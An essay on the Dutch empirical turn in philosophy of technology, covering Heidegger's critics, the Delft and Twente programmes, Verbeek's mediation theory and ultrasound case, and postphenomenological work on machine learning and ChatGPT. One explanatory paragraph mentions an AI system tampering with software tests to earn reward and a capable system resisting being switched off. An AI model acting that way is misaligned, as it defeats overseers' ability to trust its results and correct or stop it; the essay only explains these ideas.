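# Postphenomenology, the Dutch empirical turn and the risks of advanced AI

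## How Dutch philosophers turned from Technology to technologies

Philosophers of technology ask what technology is, how it changes people and societies, and how people ought to act in relation to it. In the late 1990s, philosophers at three Dutch technical universities (Delft University of Technology, the University of Twente and Eindhoven University of Technology) stopped theorising about Technology as a single force in history and began to study particular technologies and the practices of the engineers who make them. This change is called the empirical turn.

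The Dutch built partly on American work. At Twente they took up postphenomenology, Don Ihde's approach, which examines how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. At Delft, where engineering design was the main subject, they later adopted value-sensitive design, a method developed by Batya Friedman and her colleagues for taking account of human values throughout the design process. Both approaches suit devices that people already use or that engineers are already designing. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case, because the gravest dangers people attribute to it, up to human extinction, concern what more capable future systems might do. Whether the Dutch school has engaged those dangers, set them aside on principle or lacked the means to recognize them depends partly on what its founders were rejecting in the 1990s, and why.

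### What the founders rejected

In *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, the Twente philosopher Philip Brey (2010) calls the older tradition "classical" philosophy of technology and says it was dominant from roughly the 1920s until well into the 1980s. It responded to an earlier optimism, expressed in Descartes's seventeenth-century promise that science would make people masters and possessors of nature. Two world wars, Hiroshima, monotonous factory work and environmental damage made that promise look naive.

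The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) came to technology through the larger question of what it means for anything to be. He held that every age has its own understanding of being, which nobody chooses and which determines in advance how things can appear to people. In the modern age, he thought, things appear as "standing reserve", or stock kept ready for use. A river becomes a supply of power and a forest a supply of timber, and people come to regard one another in the same way. He saw machines as a symptom of this outlook. On this view, a better machine changes nothing essential, and neither does a decision to use machines more wisely, because whoever makes the decision already sees the world as stock.

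According to Brey's summary, the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) argued that technology had become an unstoppable, autonomous force that built social and political institutions according to its own logic and undermined people's power to determine their own lives. Heidegger was describing how reality appears, and Ellul a social process that nobody steers, but if either is right, it hardly matters which technology one looks at.

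Their successors found this too gloomy, too deterministic and too abstract. In Brey's account, they complained that the classical authors had little interest in the good that technology does. From the 1980s onwards, researchers in the new field of science and technology studies argued that engineers could have designed a given technology differently, and users could have used it differently, with very different results for society. A force with a logic of its own would leave no room for such choices. The charge of abstraction was the most damaging. Authors who wrote about technology as a whole, with a capital T, had few facts to support their grand claims and could hardly tell anyone how to develop or use a technology better.

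Hans Achterhuis, who held the chair at Twente in the 1990s, had followed this tradition himself but came to criticise its evidence. Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, takes the American critic Lewis Mumford as his example. Mumford claimed that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* had become a plain description of modern life. Achterhuis found that Mumford supported this claim almost entirely with other texts: forecasts from the RAND Corporation, a remark of Huxley's own and a nineteenth-century utopian novel. Mumford wrote of computers and robots running every household as if they existed, and ended with humanity building an "electronic God". He cited no research on how Americans were living with their new machines. Achterhuis concluded that the argument had no force, and that the only remedy was social research into people's experience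 of technology.

He was right about Mumford's evidence, though a badly supported prophecy may still come true. His own counter-evidence was sometimes thin. He answered Michel Foucault's picture of a society under constant surveillance with a statement from a Dutch Green Left party programme that a third of the inhabitants of the big cities did not live at their registered address. That figure counts against complete surveillance in the Netherlands of the 1990s, but it could not be used to predict what later systems would make possible. Any study of people's present experience has the same limit, so a philosopher who trusts only such studies will have little to say about a machine that nobody has yet built.

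Achterhuis still credited the classical authors with seeing that modern technology is historically new, and more than applied science or an instrument. He denied that philosophy should become an empirical science, but he did ask it to be open to correction. He complained that he could think of no finding that would falsify the theory of Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher who held that modern devices turn people into disengaged consumers. Achterhuis argued that when people in rich countries reported in surveys that they were happy, Borgmann in effect fell back on a notion of real happiness that the surveys could not refute.

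Three groups of critics called for empirical study of technology, but they disagreed about what had caused the old pessimism. Bosschaert and Blok (2022) compared their explanations in *The ‘Empirical’ in the Empirical Turn*. Postphenomenologists blamed abstraction itself, because if the essence of technology is bad, no single device can be judged good. The American critical theorist Andrew Feenberg did not object to abstract theory, but blamed the particular theories behind the pessimism, which tied technology to a fixed essence and a fixed course. Analytic philosophers, who work chiefly by clarifying concepts and arguments, blamed the habit of passing moral judgement before describing anything. According to Bosschaert and Blok, none of the three groups made sufficiently clear what would count as an empirical study.

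### Three departments

Brey's *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology* gives the fullest first-hand history of this turn. Brey was a young assistant professor at Delft when Peter Kroes arrived there as full professor in 1995. Brey moved to Twente the next year and went on to hold a chair there. He says he played a small part in the events himself, as Achterhuis asked him for ideas about the Twente programme and later credited him as one of its inspirations.

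Brey's explanation is partly administrative. In the mid-1990s a new national rule required Dutch university research programmes to have a well-defined focus, and the three departments independently chose the philosophy of technology. Brey calls this a lucky congruence.

Kroes was probably the first in the Netherlands to propose an empirical turn, at a time when his department had three members. He told his colleagues that philosophers had written about the consequences of technology but neglected technology itself, and asked how anyone could understand the consequences without understanding the technology. The Delft philosophers therefore studied engineering design, using tools from the theory of knowledge, ontology (the study of what kinds of things there are) and the philosophy of science. One of their topics was the dual nature of artefacts. A screwdriver has a physical structure, which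 a physicist could describe completely without mentioning screws, and a function, which depends on what its designers and users intend.

At Eindhoven, Anthonie Meijers, who had held a part-time post at Delft, led a programme in the same analytic style, with more attention to what engineers know and how their sciences relate to the natural sciences. The common statement of this side of the turn is *The empirical turn in the philosophy of technology*, a collection that Kroes and Meijers edited in 2000. Brey reports that the editors wanted the field to resemble the philosophy of science and to put description before evaluation, without dropping moral questions altogether. In a passage that Bosschaert and Blok quote, the editors gave their main aim as clarifying the conceptual frameworks that people use when they describe technology accurately. Being "empirical" in this sense did not require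 philosophers to run surveys.

The Twente programme began just after the department's previous programme had received a poor research evaluation. Its members were in their late fifties and sixties, and Achterhuis needed new ideas. He and his colleagues continued to study the consequences of technology for human beings, society and the environment, but they changed their method, examining specific technologies and practices instead of technology in general. Their work was closer than the Delft group's to the German and French traditions of phenomenology and social criticism, and it drew on ethics, political philosophy and philosophical anthropology. They also studied design, but to understand how technologies affect society, whereas the Delft group wanted to understand designing for its own sake.

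Achterhuis introduced his version of the turn by presenting the work of American philosophers. *Van Stoommachine tot Cyborg* ("From Steam Engine to Cyborg"), published by Ambo in 1997, was a Dutch volume on thinkers from the New World. Achterhuis's own chapter (1997) was titled *Andrew Feenberg; afscheid van de dystopie* ("Andrew Feenberg; farewell to dystopia"). The English version of the book appeared in 2001 as Achterhuis's *American Philosophy of Technology: The Empirical Turn*. In it, six philosophers associated with Twente each discussed one American: Borgmann, Feenberg, Ihde, Hubert Dreyfus, Donna Haraway or Langdon Winner. Peter-Paul Verbeek, later the best-known member of the Twente group, wrote the chapter on Ihde, and Ihde wrote the foreword. The Twente philosophers thus took much of what is now called the Dutch approach from Americans who had been at work since the 1980s or earlier.

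Only the Twente branch, then, inherited the questions of Heidegger and his contemporaries and tried to answer them with better evidence. The philosophers at Delft and Eindhoven wanted to change the questions. Bosschaert and Blok observe that analytic authors, including Kroes, seem to have counted even Ihde, one of Twente's sources, among the traditional philosophers who had looked at technology only from the outside. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a criticism of Heidegger's heirs as a criticism of Dutch philosophy of technology in general, or to expect the engineering-minded philosophers to defend Ihde.

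In 2010 Brey still feared that the two kinds of philosophy would drift apart. By 2019 he reported that they were converging, helped by the movement of staff between universities. Verbeek had held a part-time post at Delft, and Ibo van de Poel, now a professor at Delft, had earned his doctorate at Twente. In Eindhoven, Vincent Müller succeeded Meijers, who retired in 2019.

### An early chapter on artificial intelligence

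AI was among the school's subjects from the beginning. The Dutch volume included a chapter on Hubert Dreyfus, *Hubert Dreyfus mens versus computer* (1997), "man versus computer", and Brey (2001) wrote the chapter in the English volume, *Hubert Dreyfus*. Dreyfus was a philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. In 1964 he wrote a report for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy. He took his arguments from Heidegger and the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He is an odd but useful figure for the empirical turn because he was a Heideggerian who examined one technology in detail and reached definite conclusions about it.

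Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by having a computer manipulate symbols according to formal rules. Suppose a program has to interpret the word "hot", which can mean "at a high temperature" or "peppery". It needs a rule for choosing between them, say, that "hot" means peppery when the text is about spicy food. But a text about a Mexican dish may use the word for temperature, so the program needs another rule for the exceptions, and so on with no evident end. Dreyfus held that people escape this regress because they first grasp a whole situation, through their bodies and their needs, and its elements get their meaning from the whole. Neural networks fitted this picture better because they learn from examples and need no explicit rules. Dreyfus still doubted that they would get far, because a network has to determine which past cases are relevant to a new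 one. In Brey's account of the difficulty, a network that generalised as well as a person would apparently need millions of processors and an artificial body, and would have to grow up roughly as a child does.

Brey concluded that events had in many respects proved Dreyfus right. In 2001 no program could understand ordinary language well or answer open-ended questions about a text. That is no longer true, since chatbots built on neural networks now routinely do both without having gone through a human childhood. The argument against explicit rules has held up better than the forecast about networks, because the later successes came from learning from examples.

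Brey's remarks on AI in society have aged better. He thought the most important ethical problems of intelligent computers lay in expert systems, programs that take over the tasks of specialists. Dreyfus thought such programs could become competent but never expert. Brey noticed that Dreyfus had not asked who decides whether a task needs an expert. Sentencing a criminal, for example, seems to need an experienced judge. But a legislature could change sentencing so that a merely competent program could do it, by ruling that only the type of crime, the criminal's record and a few other verifiable facts count.

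The danger in this example comes from giving too much authority to a machine of modest abilities. Researchers who worry about advanced AI start from very capable machines. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers or users intend. It can fail without malice: a system that engineers reward for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. An *existential risk* is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic collapse in what humanity could still achieve. The usual argument is that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because being switched off would keep it from reaching those goals, and that if it resisted successfully, people might never recover from the harm it did. Critics dispute each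 step, and one can happen without the next: a misaligned system may be too weak to do much harm, and people might lose control of a system without dying out. Ellul also believed that people had lost control, but he meant control over technology as a whole, whereas here the phrase refers to particular systems that their operators want to stop and cannot.

### Ethics, funding and policy

In 2007 the three universities formed a federation and invited their research groups to propose joint centres of excellence. The philosophers, who had recently received excellent evaluations at all three universities, won one of these, the 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology. Kroes, Meijers, Brey and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft founded it, with Van den Hoven as first director. It added a joint doctoral programme in 2008 and became 4TU.Ethics in 2018, when Wageningen University joined. By 2019 it had more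 than seventy researchers.

As the centre's name suggests, the emphasis had moved to ethics. Brey estimates that ethics came to make up as much as 80 per cent of research in some of the departments, although the movement's Delft founders had asked for description first. The main reason he gives is that both Dutch and European funders offered far more money for the ethics of technology than for other kinds of philosophy of technology. His other reasons include the demand for ethics teaching at technical universities and the founding of the centre itself.

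The philosophers helped create that supply. The Dutch research council developed a programme on responsible innovation together with the centre. Van den Hoven then lobbied the European Commission for something similar, and the Dutch scheme became one of the models for Responsible Research and Innovation, a theme throughout the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. It was meant to bring research and innovation closer to the values, needs and expectations of European society. Brey (2016) explains in *Constructive Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation* that, in practice, applicants set aside part of a project's budget for ethical questions or for work with the people whom the project would affect. A philosopher funded this way usually joins a project that engineers have already defined. The philosopher therefore has more occasion to ask about privacy, fairness or safety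 in a product under development than about whether an entire line of research could become dangerous, although the scheme does not forbid that question.

Brey welcomed the development and wanted to extend it with a "societal turn", from a reflective philosophy of technology, which produces academic publications, to a constructive one, whose practitioners work with developers, regulators and users to improve technologies and the policies that govern them. His examples included value-sensitive design and his own method for the ethical assessment of emerging technologies, which borrows from futures studies to project likely applications before they exist. In 2010 he had complained that the field lacked effective models for anticipating moral problems with future applications. Some members of the school had therefore come to regard forecasting as part of their job, despite Achterhuis's suspicion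 of prophecy.

Brey thought constructive work would depend on reflective work for its analyses, and he did not want it to replace reflective work. He could point to many dozens of European projects that had included philosophers, but he cautioned that nobody had yet studied how much their participation improved the results.

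## How technologies shape perception and moral choice

When the Twente philosophers turned to particular technologies, they needed a way to describe how a device changes its user's experience, and Don Ihde had already developed one. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, dates the name "postphenomenology" to 1993, by which time Ihde had practised the method for two decades. Peter-Paul Verbeek built a theory of technological mediation on this method, arguing that technologies help to shape what people perceive, do and value.

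### Putting a technology between person and world

Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in experience. Its central concept is intentionality, which here means that experience is always directed at something, not that something is done on purpose. Verbeek (2008) explains in *Cyborg intentionality* that people cannot see, think or feel without seeing, thinking or feeling something. A philosopher therefore cannot describe a person apart from the world they are directed at, or the world except as it appears to someone.

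Ihde argued that a device usually stands between a person and the world, and that it changes what there is to perceive. *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (Peterson and Spahn, 2010) uses the example of a thermal camera to explain Verbeek's position. A homeowner who looks through one can see where heat escapes from the house but can no longer see the true colour of the front door. The camera amplifies some aspects of the house and reduces others, so any explanation of why the house looks as it does must include the camera.

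The prefix "post" marks a disagreement with early phenomenologists, who hoped to get back to "the things themselves" and describe reality more authentically than science does. Verbeek and Ihde think there is often nothing to get back to. A radio telescope, for example, makes an image of a star from radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers have no unaided perception of that radiation to compare the image with. Ihde also borrowed from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who started from an organism living in its environment, whereas Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, started from a consciousness facing its objects.

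Ihde distinguished four ways a technology can enter the relation between a person and the world, and gave each a notation. An arrow stands for intentionality and points to what the person is directed toward. Brackets group what belongs together in the experience, and a dash marks an unspecified connection.

| Relation | Notation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology)→world | Looking at a street through glasses |
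| Hermeneutic | I→(technology–world) | Reading the temperature from a thermometer |
| Alterity | I→technology(–world) | Taking money from a cash machine |
| Background | I(–technology–world) | Working in a room while the air conditioning hums |

Someone who wears glasses soon stops noticing them, so the glasses stand on the person's side of the arrow, almost as part of the body. A thermometer stands on the other side, in what is called a hermeneutic (interpretive) relation, because it shows a number that the user has to know how to read and gives no feeling of heat or cold. In the alterity relation, from the Latin for "other", the person deals with the device itself, much as they would with another person, and the world beyond it recedes. Chatbots, which later studies in this tradition take up, seem at first sight to belong here. Air conditioning is an example of the background relation,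 which has no arrow because nobody attends to the device, although the room would feel different without it.

### One device, several uses

The same object can stand in more than one of these relations and mean different things to different people. Ihde calls this multistability. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger retells Verbeek's thought experiment about a plastic coffee cup. People see the cup as something to throw away where plastic is considered worthless, but as something to keep where it is prized. Inventors also cannot determine how their inventions will be used. According to Peterson and Spahn, the telephone was originally meant for people who were hard of hearing.

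Multistability guards against the mistake for which the empirical turn blamed Heidegger, that of deducing a technology's effects from its essence. But devices still influence how people use them. Ihde observed that a sound recorder picks up background noise that a listener hardly hears when attending only to the sounds that matter. He also pointed out that writing with a fountain pen is slow, which gives people time to think a sentence over, whereas a word processor makes rewriting easy. Postphenomenologists use the term "technological intentionality" for the way a technology directs its users' attention and action, whether or not its designers meant it to. Revolving doors, for example, were designed to keep out the wind but also keep out people in wheelchairs.

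The two concepts conflict when somebody tries to design a device for a moral purpose. Verbeek's favourite example is a couch that Sigrid Smits designed for the Dutch firm Eternally Yours. She stitched into the velour a pattern that becomes visible only as the fabric wears, hoping that owners would grow attached to the couch and keep it. Selinger reports that Verbeek himself says this works only where the owners' culture already inclines them that way. Ihde doubted that designers could produce such effects reliably at all. Because every technology has several possible uses and designers' intentions so often go unrealised, he expected that people would have to muddle through.

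### Verbeek's additions

Ihde's list of relations between people and technology runs from technologies close to the body to those people hardly notice. Verbeek added an even closer one, the cyborg relation, (I/technology)→world, which he later also called fusion. In this relation the technology merges with the body, as a pacemaker or an implanted chip does, and Verbeek also includes antidepressants. Although a person's share in an experience can be told apart from that of their glasses, Verbeek argues that this is impossible with an implant, because person and technology have become a single experiencing being. The boundary is not always so clear, however. *Embodying a translation technology*, a study of the cochlear implant, which restores hearing to deaf people, concludes that the wearer's relation to the world is hard to classify.

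His second addition revises the hermeneutic relation. Verbeek replaces the dash in I→(technology–world) with an arrow, giving I→(technology→world), to show that the technology has a directedness of its own. He calls this composite intentionality. A thermometer is directed at temperature, and its user at the thermometer's reading. Verbeek's clearest examples come from art. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans left his shutter open for several hours by starlight, so passing animals and moving leaves vanished and the picture showed only what stayed still, a landscape nobody could see with the naked eye.

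Immersion, the third addition, concerns technologies that merge with the surroundings and respond to the people in them. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, write it as I↔technology/world and give virtual and augmented reality as examples. A room that senses who has come in and adjusts the light accordingly would also qualify. Like air conditioning, the room is in the background, but it also registers its occupants, which is why the arrow has two heads.

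The second arrowhead in the scheme for immersion is unusual. Ritter complains that in the standard schemes the arrow never runs from the technology back to the person, although according to the theory technologies and people shape each other. He infers that postphenomenologists mostly study how people relate to technology and neglect what technologies contribute apart from anyone's use of them. The immersion relation partly meets this objection. In the other relations a human being still does the relating, an assumption that works well enough for thermometers but less well for a machine that carries out tasks while nobody is attending to it.

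### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's best-known case applies this vocabulary to the moral choices raised by obstetric ultrasound. When he wrote, pregnant women in the Netherlands could have two routine scans. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) describes the first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, as a way to date the pregnancy and estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold in the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. The second, at twenty weeks, examined the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week, so a couple who received bad news from the second scan still had time to act on it.

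An ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound into an image that the parents and the sonographer have to interpret, so this is a hermeneutic relation. On the screen, a fetus a few centimetres long can look as big as a newborn. It seems to float in space because the image leaves out the pregnant woman's body. The parents may learn the sex and choose a name, and many put the print in an album as the baby's first picture. Verbeek concludes that the scan encourages them to regard the fetus as a separate person.

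Ultrasound encourages people to regard the fetus as a patient. The obstetrician measures it with the help of the scanner's software and uses the measurements to estimate its risk of disease. Pregnancy becomes a process for professionals to monitor, and a congenital defect becomes preventable suffering. Professionals know things about the fetus that the woman does not, and once they see her as its environment, they may begin to watch her habits for possible harm to it. Fathers tend to feel more involved. They also find it easier to get time off work for a scan than for a visit to the midwife, because a scan counts as medical.

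Verbeek thinks the most important change is that the parents become decision-makers. The neck measurement gives only a probability. To be certain, the woman needs an amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which by Verbeek's figure caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. In many pregnancies, he says, that risk was higher than the risk of Down's syndrome. Couples who wanted certainty had to risk losing a healthy child. Declining the scan was also a choice, because most people around them had the scan and thought it irresponsible not to. Verbeek remarks that even a couple who only wanted to know the due date would find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for signs of what the fold looked like.

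Ultrasound scanning in pregnancy is an example of moral mediation. It presents parents with a question their grandparents did not have to answer, whether to end a pregnancy after seeing a scan, and it affects how they understand that question. The decision is still theirs, and Verbeek thinks a scan can influence them either way, since it may reveal a defect and may also deepen their attachment.

Verbeek overstates part of this when he writes that ultrasound gives the fetus a new "ontological status", that is, changes what kind of thing it is. Peterson and Spahn, replying to his wider claim that humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence, argue that he confuses how people come to hold a belief with whether the belief is justified. They point out that people's moral judgements also depend partly on what the Pope says, but that this does not prove that those people and the Pope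 have no separate existence. The same distinction applies to the scan. An enlarged image may explain why parents come to see a fetus as a person, but it cannot establish whether the fetus is one. Verbeek's account of the parents' decision needs only the weaker claim that people treat the fetus differently once they have seen it on a screen.

Verbeek draws on the late work of Michel Foucault to explain how people can be free when technologies influence their moral decisions. Foucault studied how the ancient Greeks and Romans dealt with sexual desire. On his reading, they deliberately gave it a form, rather than suppressing it or obeying a list of prohibitions, and in doing so made themselves into people of a certain kind. Verbeek proposes the same attitude to technology. Freedom, on this view, is the ability to take a stance towards the influences on one's life, since nobody can be without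 them. A couple might use the scan only to date the pregnancy, or accept the risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems but refuse the amniocentesis. They might also have none of the tests, or all of them if they have really chosen to.

The couple's choice is real but narrow, since they did not decide that everyone would be offered screening. Verbeek acknowledges that parents have to accept its availability as a given. He nonetheless generalises from the case, criticising precautionary approaches that "pull the emergency brake" on a threatening technology because he thinks they treat humanity and technology as two separate camps. He argues that ethicists should look less at whether a technology is acceptable and more at the quality of the practices that grow up around it, an idea that returns in the Dutch method called guidance ethics. This advice makes sense for ultrasound,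 which was part of ordinary antenatal care well before 2008. It is less convincing for a technology that nobody has yet introduced, because people can still refuse it. Verbeek did not rule out risk assessment altogether, but he wanted the ethics of technology to study mediation too.

### Taking part in morality without being an agent

The ultrasound article ends with the claim that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be able to form intentions and to be free to carry them out. Verbeek reinterpreted both conditions in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011), and the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel laid out the argument in a 2012 symposium on the book. "Intention" comes from the Latin *intendere*, to direct, and artefacts direct people's actions, so in that sense they can have intentionality without having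 minds. Verbeek understands freedom as the ability to relate to what influences one, and holds that people and technologies have it in combination, though artefacts do not have it by themselves. When one person shoots another, Verbeek locates the agency in the combination of the gun and the shooter, but he adds that he does not mean to deny the shooter's responsibility.

Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, philosophers at Eindhoven, thought this absurd. Their article opens with the suicide attack on the Moscow metro in March 2010, for which, they note, hardly anyone would hold the bomb responsible. They grant that technologies influence people, often in ways no one foresaw, but deny that this makes a technology active. The active party is whoever decides to produce or sell it. A path through an Alpine valley also guides walkers in one direction, and nobody ascribes intentions to a path. In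 the symposium, Peterson took a passage in which Verbeek ascribes intentionality to binoculars and thermometers and replaced the word "technologies" with "mountains". He argued that the Matterhorn also gives people experiences they could not otherwise have, so by Verbeek's criterion it should share in intentionality.

These arguments reflect a practical worry that Verbeek spreads responsibility too thinly. Peterson and Spahn warned in a footnote that philosophers who give artefacts a moral role may tempt people to blame the bombs and chemicals for an atrocity and pay too little attention to the human beings who used them. They called this a pragmatic remark and did not claim that it refuted anyone. Peterson's discussion of the shooting makes the worry more specific. If the person and the gun together are the agent, and the person is also fully responsible, then Verbeek has two agents for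 a single act and must explain how they share the blame.

Verbeek complained in a 2014 chapter that his critics had misread him. Technologies are involved in moral agency, he wrote, but that does not make them moral agents. He made the same point in *Can there be ethics in things?*, a page from a FutureLearn online course. A thing contributes to moral action only through people's relations with it, he argued, and this kind of agency requires both the person and the thing. He said the theory widens responsibility rather than excusing people by blaming cars for accidents, because designers and users who know how a technology influences behaviour can be expected to take that influence into account.

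Verbeek's complaint is only partly fair, since Peterson and Spahn had quoted his own words about distributed agency. But his reply does answer the charge that artefacts would take the blame. In the ultrasound case, his account even increases the number of people who bear some responsibility. A critic who looks only at the parents' decision may overlook the engineers who wrote the measuring software and the officials who decided to offer the scan to everyone. It remains unclear how much responsibility each of them bears. Van de Poel noticed that Verbeek says in one place that artefacts cannot bear moral responsibility, and in another that the "amalgam" of humans and technologies bears it. The second statement would be little help to a committee deciding who should compensate an injured patient.

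Van de Poel also rejected the inference that an artefact has agency because the combination of person and artefact has it. A person can think, but it does not follow that the person's leg can. He suggested that Verbeek had chosen the wrong concept. Laws and social structures influence behaviour, and people make them and judge them morally, yet no one regards a law as a moral agent. In a similar proposal that he called structural ethics, Philip Brey (2014) treats artefacts as "moral factors". He expects that even advanced robots capable of moral deliberation will probably lack important features of human agents.

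Even Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts can make a moral difference. A terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase does something far worse if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb. But they hold that only individual actions can be right or wrong. They therefore disagree with Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, who suggested judging a technology by the set of actions it makes available to people and by how attractive it makes each one. If engineers invented a source of clean energy that nobody would ever use, Peterson and Spahn would see no reason to call the world better for it. But an option that people never take can still change their situation. A couple who refuse an ultrasound scan, for example, must now explain their refusal. One can accept all this, and keep nearly everything of value in Verbeek's analysis of ultrasound, without attributing any agency to the scanner.

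### What the case studies can prove

Robert Rosenberger and Verbeek set out the method in *A Field Guide to Postphenomenology* (2015). According to Ritter, they require every study to rest on empirical work, usually a case study, and then to analyse conceptually what the technology implies for knowledge, ethics or politics. The empirical work can be modest, as in Verbeek's ultrasound article, which relied on other researchers' work, medical facts and, for one claim, a newspaper. Verbeek has also drawn on his own life, writing that a scan "fundamentally shaped" his and his wife's experience of their unborn child, as quoted on the website Public Discourse.

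A second source of evidence is variation, a procedure Ihde took from Husserl. Husserl imagined changing a thing's features one at a time to find out which it could not lose. Ihde applied the procedure to technologies and their uses, and found several stable patterns rather than the single essence Husserl had looked for. A single well-described use is enough to refute the claim that a device has only one possible meaning. The procedure cannot show how common each use is, and it covers only uses that someone has observed or imagined.

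Other researchers ask people about their experience of a technology. For the Danish master's thesis *Exploring the Non-Medical Ultrasound Scan*, Lyster-Clausen (2017) interviewed expectant mothers and observed clinics where women with low-risk pregnancies have scans for no medical reason. She sorted her findings into five themes and interpreted them using mediation theory. Such interviews can correct a philosopher's guess about how a scan feels, but they cannot establish how the same women would have felt without it. They also do little to test mediation theory if the researcher has adopted it from the start.

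Some legislators have required women to have an ultrasound scan and be shown images of the fetus before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* points out that such laws assume that seeing the fetus changes what a woman decides. Verbeek's case study gives reasons to think that it might, and equally good reasons to think that screening leads to more abortions. He reports, citing a newspaper, that the twenty-week scan appeared to have increased abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. Finding out which effect is stronger would require comparing large numbers of women who saw the images with otherwise similar women who did not. A case study cannot settle that question, but it can show investigators what to look for in such a comparison and reveal influences that nobody had thought to measure, like the one on a father's time off work.

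Ritter asks how postphenomenologists decide which technology to study and finds no settled criterion. The newest devices are not necessarily the most important, and nobody can identify the most transformative ones before analysing them. If philosophers choose according to society's needs, they depend on whoever defines those needs, a problem related to other critics' charge of political blindness. Ultrasound was a fortunate choice because millions of people had used it and anthropologists and nurses had already written about it. A philosopher who waits for that much material will usually be studying a technology that people have already accepted.

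## Mediation theory applied to machine learning and chatbots

Verbeek could study ultrasound through the experience of a whole generation of parents, but philosophers writing about chatbots had less evidence to draw on. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and early in 2024 the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* was already receiving articles about it for a special collection. The contributors argued mostly from everyday examples and older texts. Although Delft publishes the journal, they were no longer mainly Dutch, and included philosophers in Bangkok and Bochum and a computer scientist in the United States.

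Engineers build chatbots with machine learning, in which a system learns from examples. Postphenomenologists began studying machine learning before most people had used a chatbot.

### Uncertain cameras, bowls and trousers

In 2021 Benjamin, of the philosophy department at Twente, and colleagues asked what designers could do with the uncertainty of learned systems besides reducing it or explaining it away. They distinguished data uncertainty, which comes from noise in what a system measures, such as a blurred edge in a photograph, from model uncertainty. The latter arises because a trained model is only one of many that would fit the same data, and because it may fail in a setting unlike its training. They proposed that designers treat both kinds as properties of their material, as a carpenter works with the grain of wood.

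Benjamin and colleagues reinterpreted four existing design projects, including one by their co-author James Pierce, rather than recruiting users of their own. Two of the projects were imagined scenarios. In Pierce's, a home security camera that has learned to detect people cannot distinguish its owner's porch from the one next door, and it may report a portrait on the side of a delivery lorry as a person. They call this *pattern leakage*, because patterns that a model has learned spill into the world it is supposed to represent. In the second scenario, online workers look at possibly harmful images while wearing a headset that detects a brain signal associated with recognition, so that the images can be sorted by the workers' brain activity. But the detector learned the signal in a laboratory, and elsewhere it may count other brain activity as recognition. If a social network filtered its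 news feed this way, errors in reading the workers' brain activity would affect what everyone else saw.

The standard notation for a background relation has no place for what the camera does, so Benjamin and colleagues extended it:

I(–camera/(recognition→[world])/home)

The camera is in the background of domestic life, like air conditioning, but it is also directed at something, as the inner arrow shows. The square brackets indicate that the training data have already sorted the world into things the camera can detect.

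Engineers could have described most of this without drawing on Ihde. They call a wrongly detected person a false positive, and they know that models fail on unfamiliar data. The theory adds the question of what happens once a household begins to treat the camera's detections as facts about the street, which an imaginary scenario cannot answer.

The two remaining projects produced objects that people lived with. Wakkary and colleagues gave households sets of three bowls that beeped messages to each other in Morse code and did not respond to their owners. Each bowl learned when other bowls were most likely to be active. At a workshop after six weeks, one participant said they still tried to grab the bowls while they were communicating, and another liked the idea of leaving them alone. Biggs and Desjardins lent cyclists trousers whose legs moved up or down in places that the sea was predicted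 to threaten within 30 to 50 years. The cyclists went looking for the edges of these zones, and one reflected on how different life there would be without the waterfront parks. Benjamin and colleagues call this effect *futures creep*, meaning that predictions alter how people experience the present.

These remarks are evidence that such objects can make people think about time, but weaker evidence that machine learning contributed. Bowls that beeped at random might have aroused the same curiosity. The trousers compared the wearer's position with fixed zones on a map that the designers had deliberately enlarged. When the legs wavered at a boundary, the cyclists were probably feeling errors in satellite positioning, not the uncertainty of the sea-level model.

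By the end the formulas had become unwieldy, and Benjamin and colleagues admitted that they were using the slash in two different ways. They therefore proposed a new type, the *horizonal relation*. A person who opens a news feed uses the app and reads what it shows, but a model has already selected what there is to read. The same holds for recommended songs and predicted traffic jams. Critics of social media had often made the political version of this point, but describing the experience in Ihde's terms does require the new type, because a background technology such as air conditioning affects how a room feels without choosing what is in it.

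### A machine that answers

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, asked how such a model interprets the world for its users. They started from Ihde's "material hermeneutics". Hermeneutics was originally the theory of interpreting texts. Ihde extended it to things people read with the help of instruments, as a radiologist reads an X-ray film.

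In Ihde's example, the radiologist does the interpreting. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren claim that ChatGPT also does some of the interpreting, which makes it a "hermeneutic agent". They draw on a few harmless everyday uses, such as asking an image generator for a surrealist picture of the inside of a language model. They leave open whether ChatGPT understands anything as a person does. They consider it enough that ChatGPT takes in one text and produces another that people find meaningful enough for practical purposes, such as polishing a business email.

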